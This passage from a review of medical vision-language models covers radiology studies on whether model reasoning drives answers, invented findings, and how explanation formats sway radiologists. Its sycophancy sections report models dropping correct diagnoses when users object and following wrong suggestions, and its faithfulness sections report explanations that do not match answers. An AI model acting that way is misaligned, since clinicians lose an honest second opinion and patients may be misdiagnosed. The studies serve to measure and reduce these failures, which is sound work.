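Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the clinical content. The researchers also presented the same edited text as evidence without the instruction to trust it. MedGemma's rate of changed answers fell by 9 percentage points, so about a sixth of its apparent use of the evidence was deference to that instruction. LLaVA-Med's rate did not change significantly. When only the stated source of the text varied, MedGemma changed its answer slightly more often for "a senior radiologist's note" (46.1%) than for "a medical student's note" (42.5%). LLaVA-Med treated these two labels alike, but it changed its answer far less often when the label was "your own earlier finding".

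So the written reasoning usually affects the answer in these two models. A radiologist also needs the reasoning to match the image, because a model can make up a finding and then reason from it consistently. Replacing the image with a grey rectangle made both models follow the edited evidence more often, by 2.4 points for LLaVA-Med and 12.4 for MedGemma. The real image had therefore made them less likely to follow false text, though only slightly for LLaVA-Med.

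Both models were worst at following changes of side. When edited reasoning replaced their own, LLaVA-Med followed 17.2% of changes between left and right and MedGemma followed 47.4%, compared with 86.0% and 74.3% of changes to whether something was present. The left-right figures come from only 29 and 38 questions, but the result is worrying because confusing left and right can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side. A radiologist can't assume that a model's answer is based on the side named in its explanation.

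### Why models invent findings, and training them to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace invented findings to the way models learn. Training lowers a model's loss, a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. The researchers prove that a model which makes the best use of the image and one which makes the best guess from the question alone differ in average loss by a simple amount:

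**loss without the image − loss with the image = information the image adds once the question is known**

Suppose the answer is yes for 95% of the training questions that ask whether a finding is present. A model that ignores the image and assigns yes a probability of 95% has an average loss of about 0.29 bits, so even perfect use of the image can lower the loss by no more than that. If the answers were evenly split, using the image could lower the loss by up to one bit. Training on predictable questions therefore does little to teach a model to use the image. The usual training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to respond to such cases.

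To remedy this, Ahmed and colleagues supplied such examples. They first trained models to match each question with the right image. They then showed each question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind, and trained the models to decline to answer in the last three cases. The ten models included Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B, and the images ranged from chest X-rays to documents. Before training, the models gave unsupported answers to 45.0–88.2% of questions with blank or wrong images. Afterwards, they did so for 2.9–18.1%.

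The remaining failures occurred mostly when the wrong image was of the same kind as the right one. In a hospital, this would mean the model was given another patient's chest X-ray, which is probably the mistake a radiologist would most want it to catch. The training also made models decline some questions even when they had the right image, at rates from 3.5% to 25.0% across four training runs of a single model, and a radiologist would soon tire of the model at the higher rates.

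Another approach is to train models on reasoning tied to marked regions. For *S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), doctors drew boxes around relevant structures in about 12,000 brain MRI slices, described and graded what they saw, and linked these findings to a dementia diagnosis. Models trained on this material classified dementia more accurately than models trained on explanations written by GPT-4.1. But the slices came from only 64 patients, nine of them in the test set, so it is unclear how well the gain would carry over to other patients.

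### Objecting to a right answer

In *To Agree or To Be Right?*, Aranya and Desai (2026) tested six small models for sycophancy, the habit of dropping a right answer when the user merely disagrees. They asked each model 1,151 questions about radiology and pathology images and challenged every correct answer in three separate conversations. In the first, a senior radiologist preferred a named wrong answer. In the second, five certified radiologists had all chosen the wrong answer. In the third, the latest American College of Radiology guidelines supported it.

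The table gives the share of right answers that each model kept on VQA-RAD, the set of questions about radiology images that *Position, Not Provenance* also used. The last column measures how prone each model is to hallucination, meaning statements that the image does not support, so lower values are better.

| Model | Senior radiologist | Panel of five | Guideline | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
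| IDEFICS2 | 21.5% | 32.6% | 36.8% | 0.711 |
| LLaVA-Med | 22.4% | 4.2% | 15.1% | 0.626 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 3.8% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 0.663 |
| MedGemma | 0.2% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.492 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.944 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.309 |

Qwen3-VL changed every correct answer under every kind of challenge, on all three sets of questions, even though it had assigned its original answers an average probability of about 0.9. Every model kept fewer than 40% of its correct answers under each kind of challenge.

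Aranya and Desai conclude that there is a trade-off between grounding and resistance, in which the models that hallucinate least are the most sycophantic. Qwen3-VL and MedGemma fit this, but LLaVA-1.5 has the worst hallucination score and also gave way almost every time. Pooling the six models' results on the three sets of questions gives a significant correlation of −0.53 between hallucination and sycophancy scores (p = 0.023), but this counts each model three times. With one average per model, the correlation is similar but not statistically significant.

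The two scores may also be linked by their construction. The sycophancy score weights each abandoned answer by the model's original confidence, and the hallucination score measures the model's uncertainty in the words it generates. A confident model that abandons its answers will therefore tend to score badly on sycophancy and well on hallucination. If we ignore confidence and use the average share of right answers kept, the rank correlation between hallucination and resistance on VQA-RAD is only about 0.37, which means very little with six models. The low resistance rates are much better established than the trade-off.

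A radiologist consults a model to get a second opinion, and a model that adopts the radiologist's view as soon as it is stated can't provide one. Deferring might still make a small model that often makes mistakes more accurate, because five radiologists who agree are usually right. But the challenges contained no observation about the image, so they couldn't have helped the model interpret it differently.

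### Suggesting a wrong answer in the question

A radiologist can also influence the model before it answers, by mentioning a suspected diagnosis. In *EchoBench*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 models and 2,122 medical images from 18 specialties. They added a wrong suggestion to each question, in the voice of a patient, a medical student or a physician. For example, a patient might say they had read the wrong answer online, and a physician might say they were sure of it from years of experience.

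The models followed the wrong suggestion most of the time. Among the commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed it least often, at 46.0% of the time, and GPT-4.1 followed it 59.2% of the time. Training on medical data did not reliably help. Two of the four medical models, LLaVA-Med and Qilin-Med-VL-Chat, followed the wrong suggestion more than 97% of the time.

These rates probably exaggerate the problem, because the researchers kept only prompts that had worked in preliminary trials and counted every answer that matched the suggestion, including mistakes the model would have made anyway. The share of answers that changed was lower, at 37.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 50.6% for GPT-4.1. Even these lower rates are a good reason for a radiologist to describe what they see and ask for the model's opinion before naming the diagnosis they suspect.

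### Filtering out the pressure

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, tried to reduce sycophancy with a prompt called VIPER. The prompt instructs the model to first summarize the image findings and medical facts, leaving out criticism, emotional appeals and claims about what other people think. The model is then supposed to answer as a medical expert, citing the visual evidence from that summary. The fresh summary is meant to influence the answer more than the pressure earlier in the conversation.

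Across 16 models, VIPER led the model to keep the right answer in an average of 40.6% of cases where the model had previously abandoned it under pressure. Asking the model to reason step by step achieved only 24.5%, perhaps because the model then wrote a longer justification for the wrong answer. VIPER's rate was 94.7% with Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 69.4% with GPT-4o.

However, simply telling the model to act as a confident expert did almost as well as VIPER. This prompt worked in about 36% of cases on average, and it beat VIPER on two of the medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedDR. VIPER was also weak against pressure in the form of an expert's correction, where a radiologist would most need it. With VIPER, models kept the right answer only 20.3% of the time under that pressure.

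The test included only pressure toward wrong answers, so it can't show whether VIPER would also discard a valid correction. The filter should let through an objection that cites a finding on the film, because the prompt tells the model to keep imaging evidence. But it would probably also let through a false finding, and a radiologist who is wrong about a diagnosis may well have misread the film.

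Simpler prompts also helped in *EchoBench*. When Yuan and colleagues added to the prompt one example of a model agreeing blindly and one of a model reasoning independently, GPT-4.1 followed 33.7% of wrong suggestions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 28.5%, with no loss of accuracy on neutral questions.

### Accepting right corrections and resisting wrong ones

A good partner gives up a wrong answer when the radiologist corrects it and keeps a right one when the radiologist is mistaken. A changed answer alone, like a REVISE message in the PXP protocol, doesn't show whether the model accepted a right correction or yielded to a wrong one. Aranya and Desai acknowledge that a model that stubbornly defends a wrong answer is also unsafe.

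Suppose a radiologist and a model disagree in 100 cases, with the radiologist right in 60 and the model in 40. If the model always switches to the radiologist's answer, it ends up right in 60 cases, and the radiologist has gained nothing from its replies. If it never switches, it is right in 40. If it switches 70% of the time regardless of who is right, it is right in 54. To do better than the radiologist, it has to switch more often when the radiologist is right than when the radiologist is wrong. If it switches in 80% of the cases where the radiologist is right and 20% of the cases where the radiologist is wrong, it ends up right in 80 cases.

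Measuring this requires two rates: the share of wrong answers that the model corrects after a right objection, and the share of right answers that it keeps after a wrong objection. These correspond to RAIR and RSR, respectively, for the expert. Yuan and colleagues come closest to measuring both. Besides testing wrong suggestions, they returned to questions that the commercial models had got wrong and gave a hint either with or without the right answer.

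| Model | Followed a wrong suggestion | Corrected a mistake, given the right answer | Corrected a mistake, not given the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 91.2% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o | 57.8% | 48.1% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.4% | 96.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.2% | 17.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 74.2% | 53.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 75.2% | 19.4% | 48.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 79.2% | 22.7% | 17.6% |
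| Grok-2-Vision | 90.0% | 50.1% | 51.5% |

Willingness to change does not appear to be a single trait, because the models that followed the most wrong suggestions did not also accept the most right corrections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the fewest wrong suggestions and accepted 91.2% of right corrections, while GPT-4.1 followed most wrong suggestions and accepted few right corrections. Oddly, GPT-4.1 corrected fewer mistakes when told the right answer than when left to find it. But it also corrected only about half of its mistakes in a separate test with three increasingly firm corrections, the last of which stated the right answer.

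The comparison has a serious gap because Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the wrong suggestions before it had answered and the right corrections afterwards. It might have accepted wrong corrections just as readily after answering. A better experiment would use the same wording at the same point in the conversation and vary only whether the correction is right.

Asking a model to reconsider without giving a reason is a poor way to check its answer. When Yuan and colleagues did this, many models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. A specific objection, such as "the left lung base looks clear to me", gives the model something to compare with the image, but a revised answer still isn't evidence that the model re-examined it.

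The sycophancy studies here all tested models released before 2026. Later models may well handle objections better, and simple prompts improved GPT-4.1's responses, which suggests that much of the weakness is avoidable. The tests with missing images included somewhat newer models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Asadi and colleagues observed that a newer version could invent findings more often than its predecessor, so newer models will not necessarily do better.

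### What an unfaithful explanation can still do

An explanation can be useful even if it had no part in producing the answer, because it may state facts that the radiologist can check. For example, if a model mentions a small nodule behind the heart, the radiologist can look there, and a real nodule matters to the patient whether or not the model's answer depended on it.

Sharma and colleagues asked three radiologists to rate reasoning about 300 chest X-rays from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written it. For factual accuracy, GPT 5.2 averaged 4.19, MedGemma 1.5 averaged 4.12 and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.83, compared with 4.88 for the human readers. The models generally scored lower for location, with GPT 5.2 averaging 3.42 and Claude Opus 4.5 averaging 2.96 on abnormal films. A radiologist should therefore check the stated side and position even when the finding is real. *HumanSightBench*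 (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses in vision-language models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, so the problem is not confined to medical images.

Some of the model's statements are much easier to check than others. A radiologist can check a claim that there is a nodule behind the heart in a few seconds, but checking a claim that the lungs are clear requires searching both lungs, which is the work they might have hoped to avoid. Even if every statement in the explanation is true, the radiologist still has to look for abnormalities the model missed.

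## How the form of an explanation affects radiologists' accuracy

The same model can give a radiologist a one-line diagnosis, a ranked list of possibilities or several paragraphs of reasoning, depending on the prompt. If one of these forms helps radiologists tell good advice from bad, a hospital could switch to it at almost no cost.

### A bare diagnosis, a list or step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. In it, 101 American radiologists, averaging 13.6 years of medical experience, each diagnosed the same 20 cases from a public quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case consisted of about 55 words of text and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from options.

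The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without a model. The others saw advice that GPT-4 had written from the text and images. Of these, 24 saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, 30 saw a differential diagnosis listing five conditions in order of likelihood, and 23 saw a chain-of-thought explanation.

The GPT-4 version dates from February 2024. The journal article places the experiment in November 2025, but a preprint from March 2025, *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions*, already reports the same results, so the experiment must be older.

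One of the patients was a 59-year-old woman with pain in an eye that had been blind for years. She had a mass in that eye socket and many more in her liver. The correct diagnosis was uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts in the pigmented middle layer of the eye. GPT-4's diagnosis without an explanation was metastatic cancer that had probably started in the eye, possibly as a melanoma. Its chain-of-thought explanation covered the symptoms, the scans and the long-standing blindness, and ended with a diagnosis of metastatic melanoma of the eye. Its differential diagnosis listed metastatic carcinoma first and then four other conditions, with a short argument for or against each, but did not include melanoma.

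As this example shows, the bare diagnosis came with some other text, often a restatement of the case. It averaged 63 words. The differential averaged 209 words and the chain-of-thought explanation 189, so the radiologists who saw a differential had at least as much to read as those who saw a chain of thought.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
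| Chain-of-thought against no help | +12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 | 0.001 |
| Bare diagnosis against no help | +5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 | 0.150 |
| Differential against no help | +2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 0.446 |
| Chain-of-thought against bare diagnosis | +7.2 | 0.3 to 14.2 | 0.040 |
| Chain-of-thought against differential | +9.7 | 3.2 to 16.3 | 0.004 |

The gain over working without a model is convincing. Some radiologists in the group without a model used the internet, as they might at work, which makes the comparison fairer. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at specialists diagnosing cases from their own field, the gain was about the same, at 13.0 points.

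The chain-of-thought group's lead over the bare-diagnosis group is less certain, because its confidence interval almost reaches zero. After adjustment for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, the article reports that the chain-of-thought group gained 15.1 points over no help, but led the bare-diagnosis group by only 7.0 points (p = 0.081) and the differential group by only 3.9 (p = 0.325). The last two figures may be mislabeled, because they look like those two groups' gains over no help. If so, the chain-of-thought group's leads would be about 8 and 11 points.

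### Whether the visible steps exposed errors

Spitzer and colleagues argue that seeing the model's steps lets radiologists check its reasoning against their own knowledge, so they can accept sound advice and override flawed advice. In *Medical diagnoses* (2026), a statement from LMU, the Munich university where several of the researchers work, Stefan Feuerriegel says a good answer is "not just correct, but verifiable".

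The study's main evidence is how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's. The table separates cases by whether GPT-4's diagnosis was right and whether its explanation was right. For the differential diagnosis, it counts a match only when the radiologist chose the first condition on GPT-4's list.

| GPT-4's advice | Bare diagnosis | Differential | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
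| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 80.0% of the time with a differential, 30.4% with a chain-of-thought explanation, and 30.6% with a bare diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were therefore no better at rejecting wrong advice than those who saw hardly any reasoning. This suggests that the gap between the two kinds of explanation arose because the differential made radiologists more likely to accept wrong advice.

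These percentages are based on few cases. GPT-4 was wrong on four of the 20 cases in its chain-of-thought explanations, on five in its bare diagnoses and on seven in the first line of its differentials. The wrong answers also differed between forms, and some may have been more plausible than others.

Radiologists can also reject a wrong diagnosis without finding the right one. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases, and the chain-of-thought group matched it at least 90.8% of the time in those cases, so these matches alone put the group's accuracy at about 73% or more. Spitzer and colleagues report that the model alone beat every group, so the group's accuracy must have been below 80%. That leaves at most about 7 percentage points from the four cases where GPT-4 was wrong, so the group diagnosed those cases correctly no more than about 37% of the time. In roughly a third or more of their decisions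 on those cases, the radiologists rejected GPT-4's wrong diagnosis and gave another wrong one.

The 94.0% in the table is even harder to reconcile with the researchers' account. If radiologists were checking the steps, mistakes in the steps should have made them more hesitant. Radiologists in the other two groups did follow correct diagnoses less often when the explanation was wrong, but those in the chain-of-thought group followed them slightly more often.

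An innocent explanation is that a radiologist who recognises the disease from the scan can ignore a bad argument for it. In the melanoma case, GPT-4 headed one of its steps "Pathological Confirmation", although the case description contained no pathology result. A radiologist could reasonably dismiss that step and still accept the diagnosis, but they would be relying on their own knowledge rather than on the visible steps.

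### Better reasoning or better advice

The chain-of-thought group also received more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. In its differential diagnoses, the right diagnosis came first in 13 cases and appeared somewhere on the list in 16.

Each case counts for 5 percentage points. If radiologists follow correct advice about nine times in ten, and almost all of them would have missed the diagnosis without it, one extra correct answer from the model adds about 4.5 points. That would be more than half of the 7.2-point lead over the diagnosis alone. The three extra correct answers could account for the whole lead over the differential diagnosis.

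Spitzer and colleagues checked this by looking only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right, or equally wrong, in all three forms. The sentence reporting the results is garbled, but accuracy appears to have been 77.6% with no help, 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, 94.0% with chain-of-thought and 95.8% with the differential. Chain-of-thought no longer had a significant advantage.

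The researchers reply, fairly, that this check leaves out the cases where the model's help made the most difference. The percentages and group sizes fit a set of just eight cases, and the radiologists could hardly have scored so high unless GPT-4 was right on nearly all of them. Such cases can't show whether seeing the model's steps helps radiologists catch its errors, but they suggest that a list is no worse than step-by-step reasoning when the model is right.

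Their better reply is an analysis of all the cases that adjusts for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. Radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high with chain-of-thought as with the bare diagnosis (p = 0.016), and about 2.8 times as high as with the differential (p < 0.001). This is the best evidence that the form itself affected accuracy. But the adjustment can't fully correct for GPT-4 having been right on different cases in different forms, because some of those cases were much easier for radiologists than others.

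Spitzer and colleagues also defend the unequal accuracy as realistic, because a prompt that asks for reasoning changes both the answer and its presentation. A hospital choosing a prompt needs to know only the total effect, which favoured chain-of-thought. But a newer model might be equally accurate with either prompt, and then only the effect of the presentation would remain.

It is less clear why the differential did so badly. The researchers suggest that a list of five named diseases looks complete, which discourages radiologists from thinking of a sixth. This would matter in a case like the one above, where the list omitted melanoma, but it does not explain why radiologists so often chose the first disease listed. They may have read the order as a ranking by probability, although GPT-4 had not calculated any probabilities.

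### Text and heatmaps on chest X-rays

Two earlier experiments, published in 2024, gave less encouraging results. Both used systems that no hospital would choose now, but the results are still informative about the people who read the explanations.

Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students, mainly from Britain and Romania, who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays in four sets of 20: one with the model's advice alone, one with a heatmap, one with a written explanation and one with both. The advice named a single finding, such as pneumonia, and participants marked it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The written explanations came from a small vision-language model trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so they were short and read like a radiologist's.

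The researchers split the explanations in half by the three radiologists' ratings of factual correctness, calling the higher-rated half good and the other half poor. Because the advice was either right or wrong, this gave four combinations of advice and explanation.

| | Poor explanation | Good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice** | Revealing: the reasons expose the mistake | Misleading: the reasons make the mistake look sound |
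| **Right advice** | Confusing: the reasons cast doubt on a right answer | Convincing: the reasons support a right answer |

A wrong diagnosis can come with a good explanation because each statement in it may be true. For example, the explanation might describe a real shadow in the lung that would fit pneumonia when the patient has something else.

Across all the films, the form of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy, because the benefits and harms cancelled out. When the advice was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. In the misleading combination, text made participants 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong advice than no explanation did.

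The same readiness to agree helped participants when the advice was right but the explanation was poor. In these confusing cases, they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heatmaps. Text had therefore made them more likely to agree with the advice, but no better at judging whether it was right.

Participants did best with text and a heatmap together when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, as it does in the revealing and convincing cases. They were then 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation, and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. Bad heatmaps seem to have been useful as warnings, because a bright patch in an irrelevant part of the film is easier to notice than an error in a short, well-written sentence. Among participants who rightly rejected the advice, the less correct a heatmap was, the more useful they found it.

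Heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation when the quality of the explanation did not match the quality of the advice. A clinician at work can't know in advance whether the two match. The heatmaps also came from an image classifier, and heatmaps from newer vision-language models may have little to do with what determined the answer.

After Kayser and colleagues corrected for the many comparisons they made, the benefit of combining text and heatmaps remained, but some other effects were no longer significant. The results on over-reliance were only modestly significant to begin with, so their size is uncertain.

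### What clinicians prefer

The participants in that experiment did not notice that text was misleading them. Almost 79% ranked either text alone or text with a heatmap as their favourite form of explanation. On average, they judged the model with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the researchers had made both equally accurate.

Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* mostly wanted heatmaps and confidence levels, and some also wanted written reasons. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. The physicians gave the highest ratings to a written report combined with a box around the abnormality, but half of the participants still trusted false diagnoses across all forms of explanation.

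Popular explanations do not necessarily improve decisions. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with a system's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised accuracy only to 88.5%, and when it led the surgeons to change their minds, 31% of the changes were wrong.

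A hospital might still prefer full reasoning because it can save time. Myronenko and colleagues asked expert radiologists to write chest X-ray reports with the help of their model's reasoning, and the average time on abnormal films fell from about 5.5 minutes to 2.5. A list of findings without reasoning saved hardly any time, because radiologists had to go back to the film to locate and describe each one. In a study by Kayser and colleagues, text explanations increased the average time per film from 36.0 to 42.8 seconds, but participants had no report to write, so the text only gave them more to read. Myronenko and colleagues developed the model they tested, and the time savings they reported do not show whether the faster reports were as accurate.

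### Marked regions and example cases

The other 2024 experiment compared two kinds of visual explanation. Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues had 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant. About three-quarters of the physicians were residents. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) article *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), some physicians saw a local explanation, a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly supported the diagnosis. Others saw a global explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

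| | Marked region | Example case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Marked regions were better when the advice was right, but the small difference under wrong advice could be due to chance. Physicians also agreed with the assistant faster when it marked a region, whether or not the advice was right. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an earlier study that also found that marking the relevant area improved accuracy, mainly among physicians who were not radiologists.

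The figures for wrong advice do not measure over-reliance directly, because nobody in the experiment read the films without advice and the researchers did not record a diagnosis before the advice appeared. Some physicians would have been wrong anyway. However, each film came with right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others, and changing the advice changed accuracy by 59 to 69 percentage points. The advice must therefore have influenced physicians very strongly, whichever explanation came with it.

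The experiment had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it cannot show whether either kind of explanation strengthened or weakened the advice's influence. It shows only that neither kind gave physicians much protection against wrong advice.

### Why text misled one group more than another

Kayser and colleagues found that text explanations made participants more willing to accept wrong advice, while Spitzer and colleagues describe their chain-of-thought group as selective. That group was selective compared with the group that saw lists, but it was no better at rejecting wrong advice than the group that saw only a diagnosis, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations similarly raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not help them override wrong advice.

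In the experiment with chest X-rays, text did most harm when the advice was wrong but the explanation was mostly correct. The chain-of-thought group also never saw this combination, because none of GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations paired a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation. Spitzer and colleagues expected this, since GPT-4 was prompted to give reasons that lead to the diagnosis. But an argument can consist of true statements and still reach a wrong conclusion, and a different set of cases might well have produced this combination.

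Expertise probably matters too, since practising radiologists with more than a decade of experience are better placed than medical students to recognise a bad argument. AuntMinnie reports that, in the Seoul study of chest imaging, good explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong suggestions, while expertise made readers less likely to accept wrong ones. But expertise does not fully protect readers, since the radiologists in the experiment with marked regions also agreed faster with wrong advice.

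The tasks also differed in how easily readers could check the text. In the melanoma case, a radiologist could confirm most of GPT-4's statements by rereading the short case description, which mentioned the blindness, the mass in the eye socket and the masses in the liver. A participant told that a chest X-ray showed a shadow at the base of the lung had to look for it on the X-ray, and people without specialist training may be unable to tell whether it is there.

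GPT-4 wrote explanations of nearly 200 words and was right 80% of the time, while the X-ray model wrote brief report-style statements and was right 70% of the time. A longer explanation gives readers more chances to notice a mistake, but it can also seem more thorough than it is.

Since these factors all differed at once, nobody can say which mattered most. To find out, researchers could show specialists and non-specialists the same wrong diagnoses, either alone or with a chain-of-thought explanation whose statements are all true. If specialists rejected more of the diagnoses when they came with reasoning, the case for showing the steps would be much stronger.

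### Reference material without a recommended answer

All the explanations so far support a particular diagnosis, or at least put one first. A model can instead collect evidence and leave the decision to the radiologist. *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for multiple-choice questions. It searches Radiopaedia for each possible answer and compiles a report with the evidence for and against each one, followed by a neutral conclusion.

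The researchers designed these reports for language models, but they also tested them with a radiologist who had seven years' experience. Working alone, the radiologist answered 53 of 104 questions correctly (51%), compared with 71 (68%) with the reports (p = 0.010). The questions were text only, so the experiment did not involve reading images.

The 17-point gain is larger than the gain from chain-of-thought explanations, but it comes from a single radiologist, who was also one of the paper's authors. The radiologist first answered the questions without help, so familiarity with them may account for some of the improvement. The experiment also did not compare the reports with an ordinary internet search, which might have found the same Radiopaedia articles.

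The same radiologist judged only 48 of the 104 reports relevant, under a strict rule that excluded any report with incorrect or off-topic content, but still did better with the reports. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, had helped turn the search results into reports and could have introduced mistakes or a bias towards one answer, so the reports were not purely reference material.

Leaving out a recommended answer prevents the most obvious form of over-reliance, in which the radiologist copies the model's answer. Citations can still make a weak claim look trustworthy. The radiologist also loses the model's judgement, which may be better than their own. With the same reports, GPT-5 answered 88% of the questions correctly, 20 percentage points more than the radiologist.

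### Explanations that cannot answer back

In all of these experiments, radiologists read an explanation written in advance. They could not ask GPT-4 why melanoma was missing from its list or point out that the case contained no pathology result. The experiments therefore measure the effect of reading an explanation, but not of discussing it with the model.

Letting radiologists reply to a model's explanation could help or harm their accuracy, since an objection might expose a weak step or prompt a more persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning radiologists to two groups, showing both the same initial explanations and letting only one group respond. They would record each radiologist's diagnosis before the explanation, after it and at the end of any conversation, to separate the effect of reading from that of the exchange.

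## When experts accept wrong advice

A radiologist can diagnose a case correctly, then abandon that diagnosis after reading a model's argument for a different one. How often this happens depends on the quality of the argument, how much the radiologist knows and how the software presents its advice.

### Good arguments for wrong diagnoses

In a study from Seoul National University Hospital, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, ten readers interpreted 100 chest cases, including X-rays and CT, MRI and PET scans. AuntMinnie names Jiyoung Song as the team's leader, while *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, a blog post by the software vendor RT Medical, names Taehee Lee. According to the blog post, readers first interpreted the cases alone. In a second session, they saw a diagnosis and rationale from one of two models, assigned at random, and picked from a list of possible diagnoses.

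One model, GPT-5, received clinical data and radiologists' written descriptions of the images, and was right in 76% of cases. The other, GPT-4o, received the same clinical data and the images themselves, and was right in 27%, so readers saw a lot of wrong advice.

The researchers report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio divides the odds in one situation by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. Suppose readers accept a wrong suggestion 40% of the time when its rationale is weak, which gives odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. If a better rationale has an odds ratio of 1.71, the odds rise to 1.14, a 53% chance. An odds ratio of 0.54 would lower the 40% to 26%.

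| What differed | Effect on the reader | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better rationale | Rejecting a right suggestion | 0.79 | 0.005 |
| Better rationale | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 1.71 | < 0.001 |
| More expert reader | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.54 | < 0.001 |
| More confident reader | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.80 | 0.007 |

AuntMinnie's article does not give the size of the change behind each ratio, such as one point on the five-point scale for rationales, so it is unclear whether expertise protects readers more than confidence does. The first two rows are easier to compare because both concern the rationale. A better rationale multiplies the odds of rejecting right advice by 0.79, so it multiplies the odds of accepting right advice by about 1.27, compared with 1.71 for wrong advice. Better rationales made readers more likely to accept both kinds of advice, and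 there is no sign that they helped readers tell the two apart.

One case was a 50-year-old woman with a lump that could be felt at the front of her chest wall. She had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lung. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a different and usually more dangerous tumour. Its rationale described a well-defined nodule that spanned the pleura and the muscles between the ribs, and that brightened strongly but unevenly after an injection of dye. It scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers who saw it accepted the model's diagnosis.

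Both tumours can look like this on a CT scan, so a reader could reject the argument only by knowing about the other tumour and noticing that the model had given no reason to exclude it. Checking the argument's statements against the images was not enough.

Some of the four who accepted the wrong advice may already have been wrong, so they did not necessarily give up a right answer. AuntMinnie gives the readers' first answers only for a second case, a man with diabetes who had mucormycosis, a fungal infection. Three of the five readers misdiagnosed him on their own. The model then suggested the right diagnosis with a rationale that scored 5 out of 5, and all five readers ended up right.

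The researchers did not assign good and bad rationales at random, so the 1.71 may partly reflect differences between the cases. A wrong diagnosis that closely resembles the right one is easier to argue for well, and readers are also more likely to believe it without any argument. A cleaner experiment would give some readers a strong rationale and others a weak one for the same wrong diagnosis.

In its summary, AuntMinnie credits the radiologists' descriptions with raising the model's accuracy from 27% to 76%, but GPT-5 is also a much stronger model than GPT-4o. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to also test GPT-5 with the images and GPT-4o with the descriptions.

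### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A model can also cite sources for its answer, which should make the answer easier to check. Chanda and colleagues tested this with written multiple-choice questions about dermatology. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. After answering each question, they saw the answer from CORA, a system running on the open model Llama-4 Scout, and the passages it had cited from clinical guidelines and a textbook. They had to judge whether each passage supported CORA's answer before keeping or changing their own.

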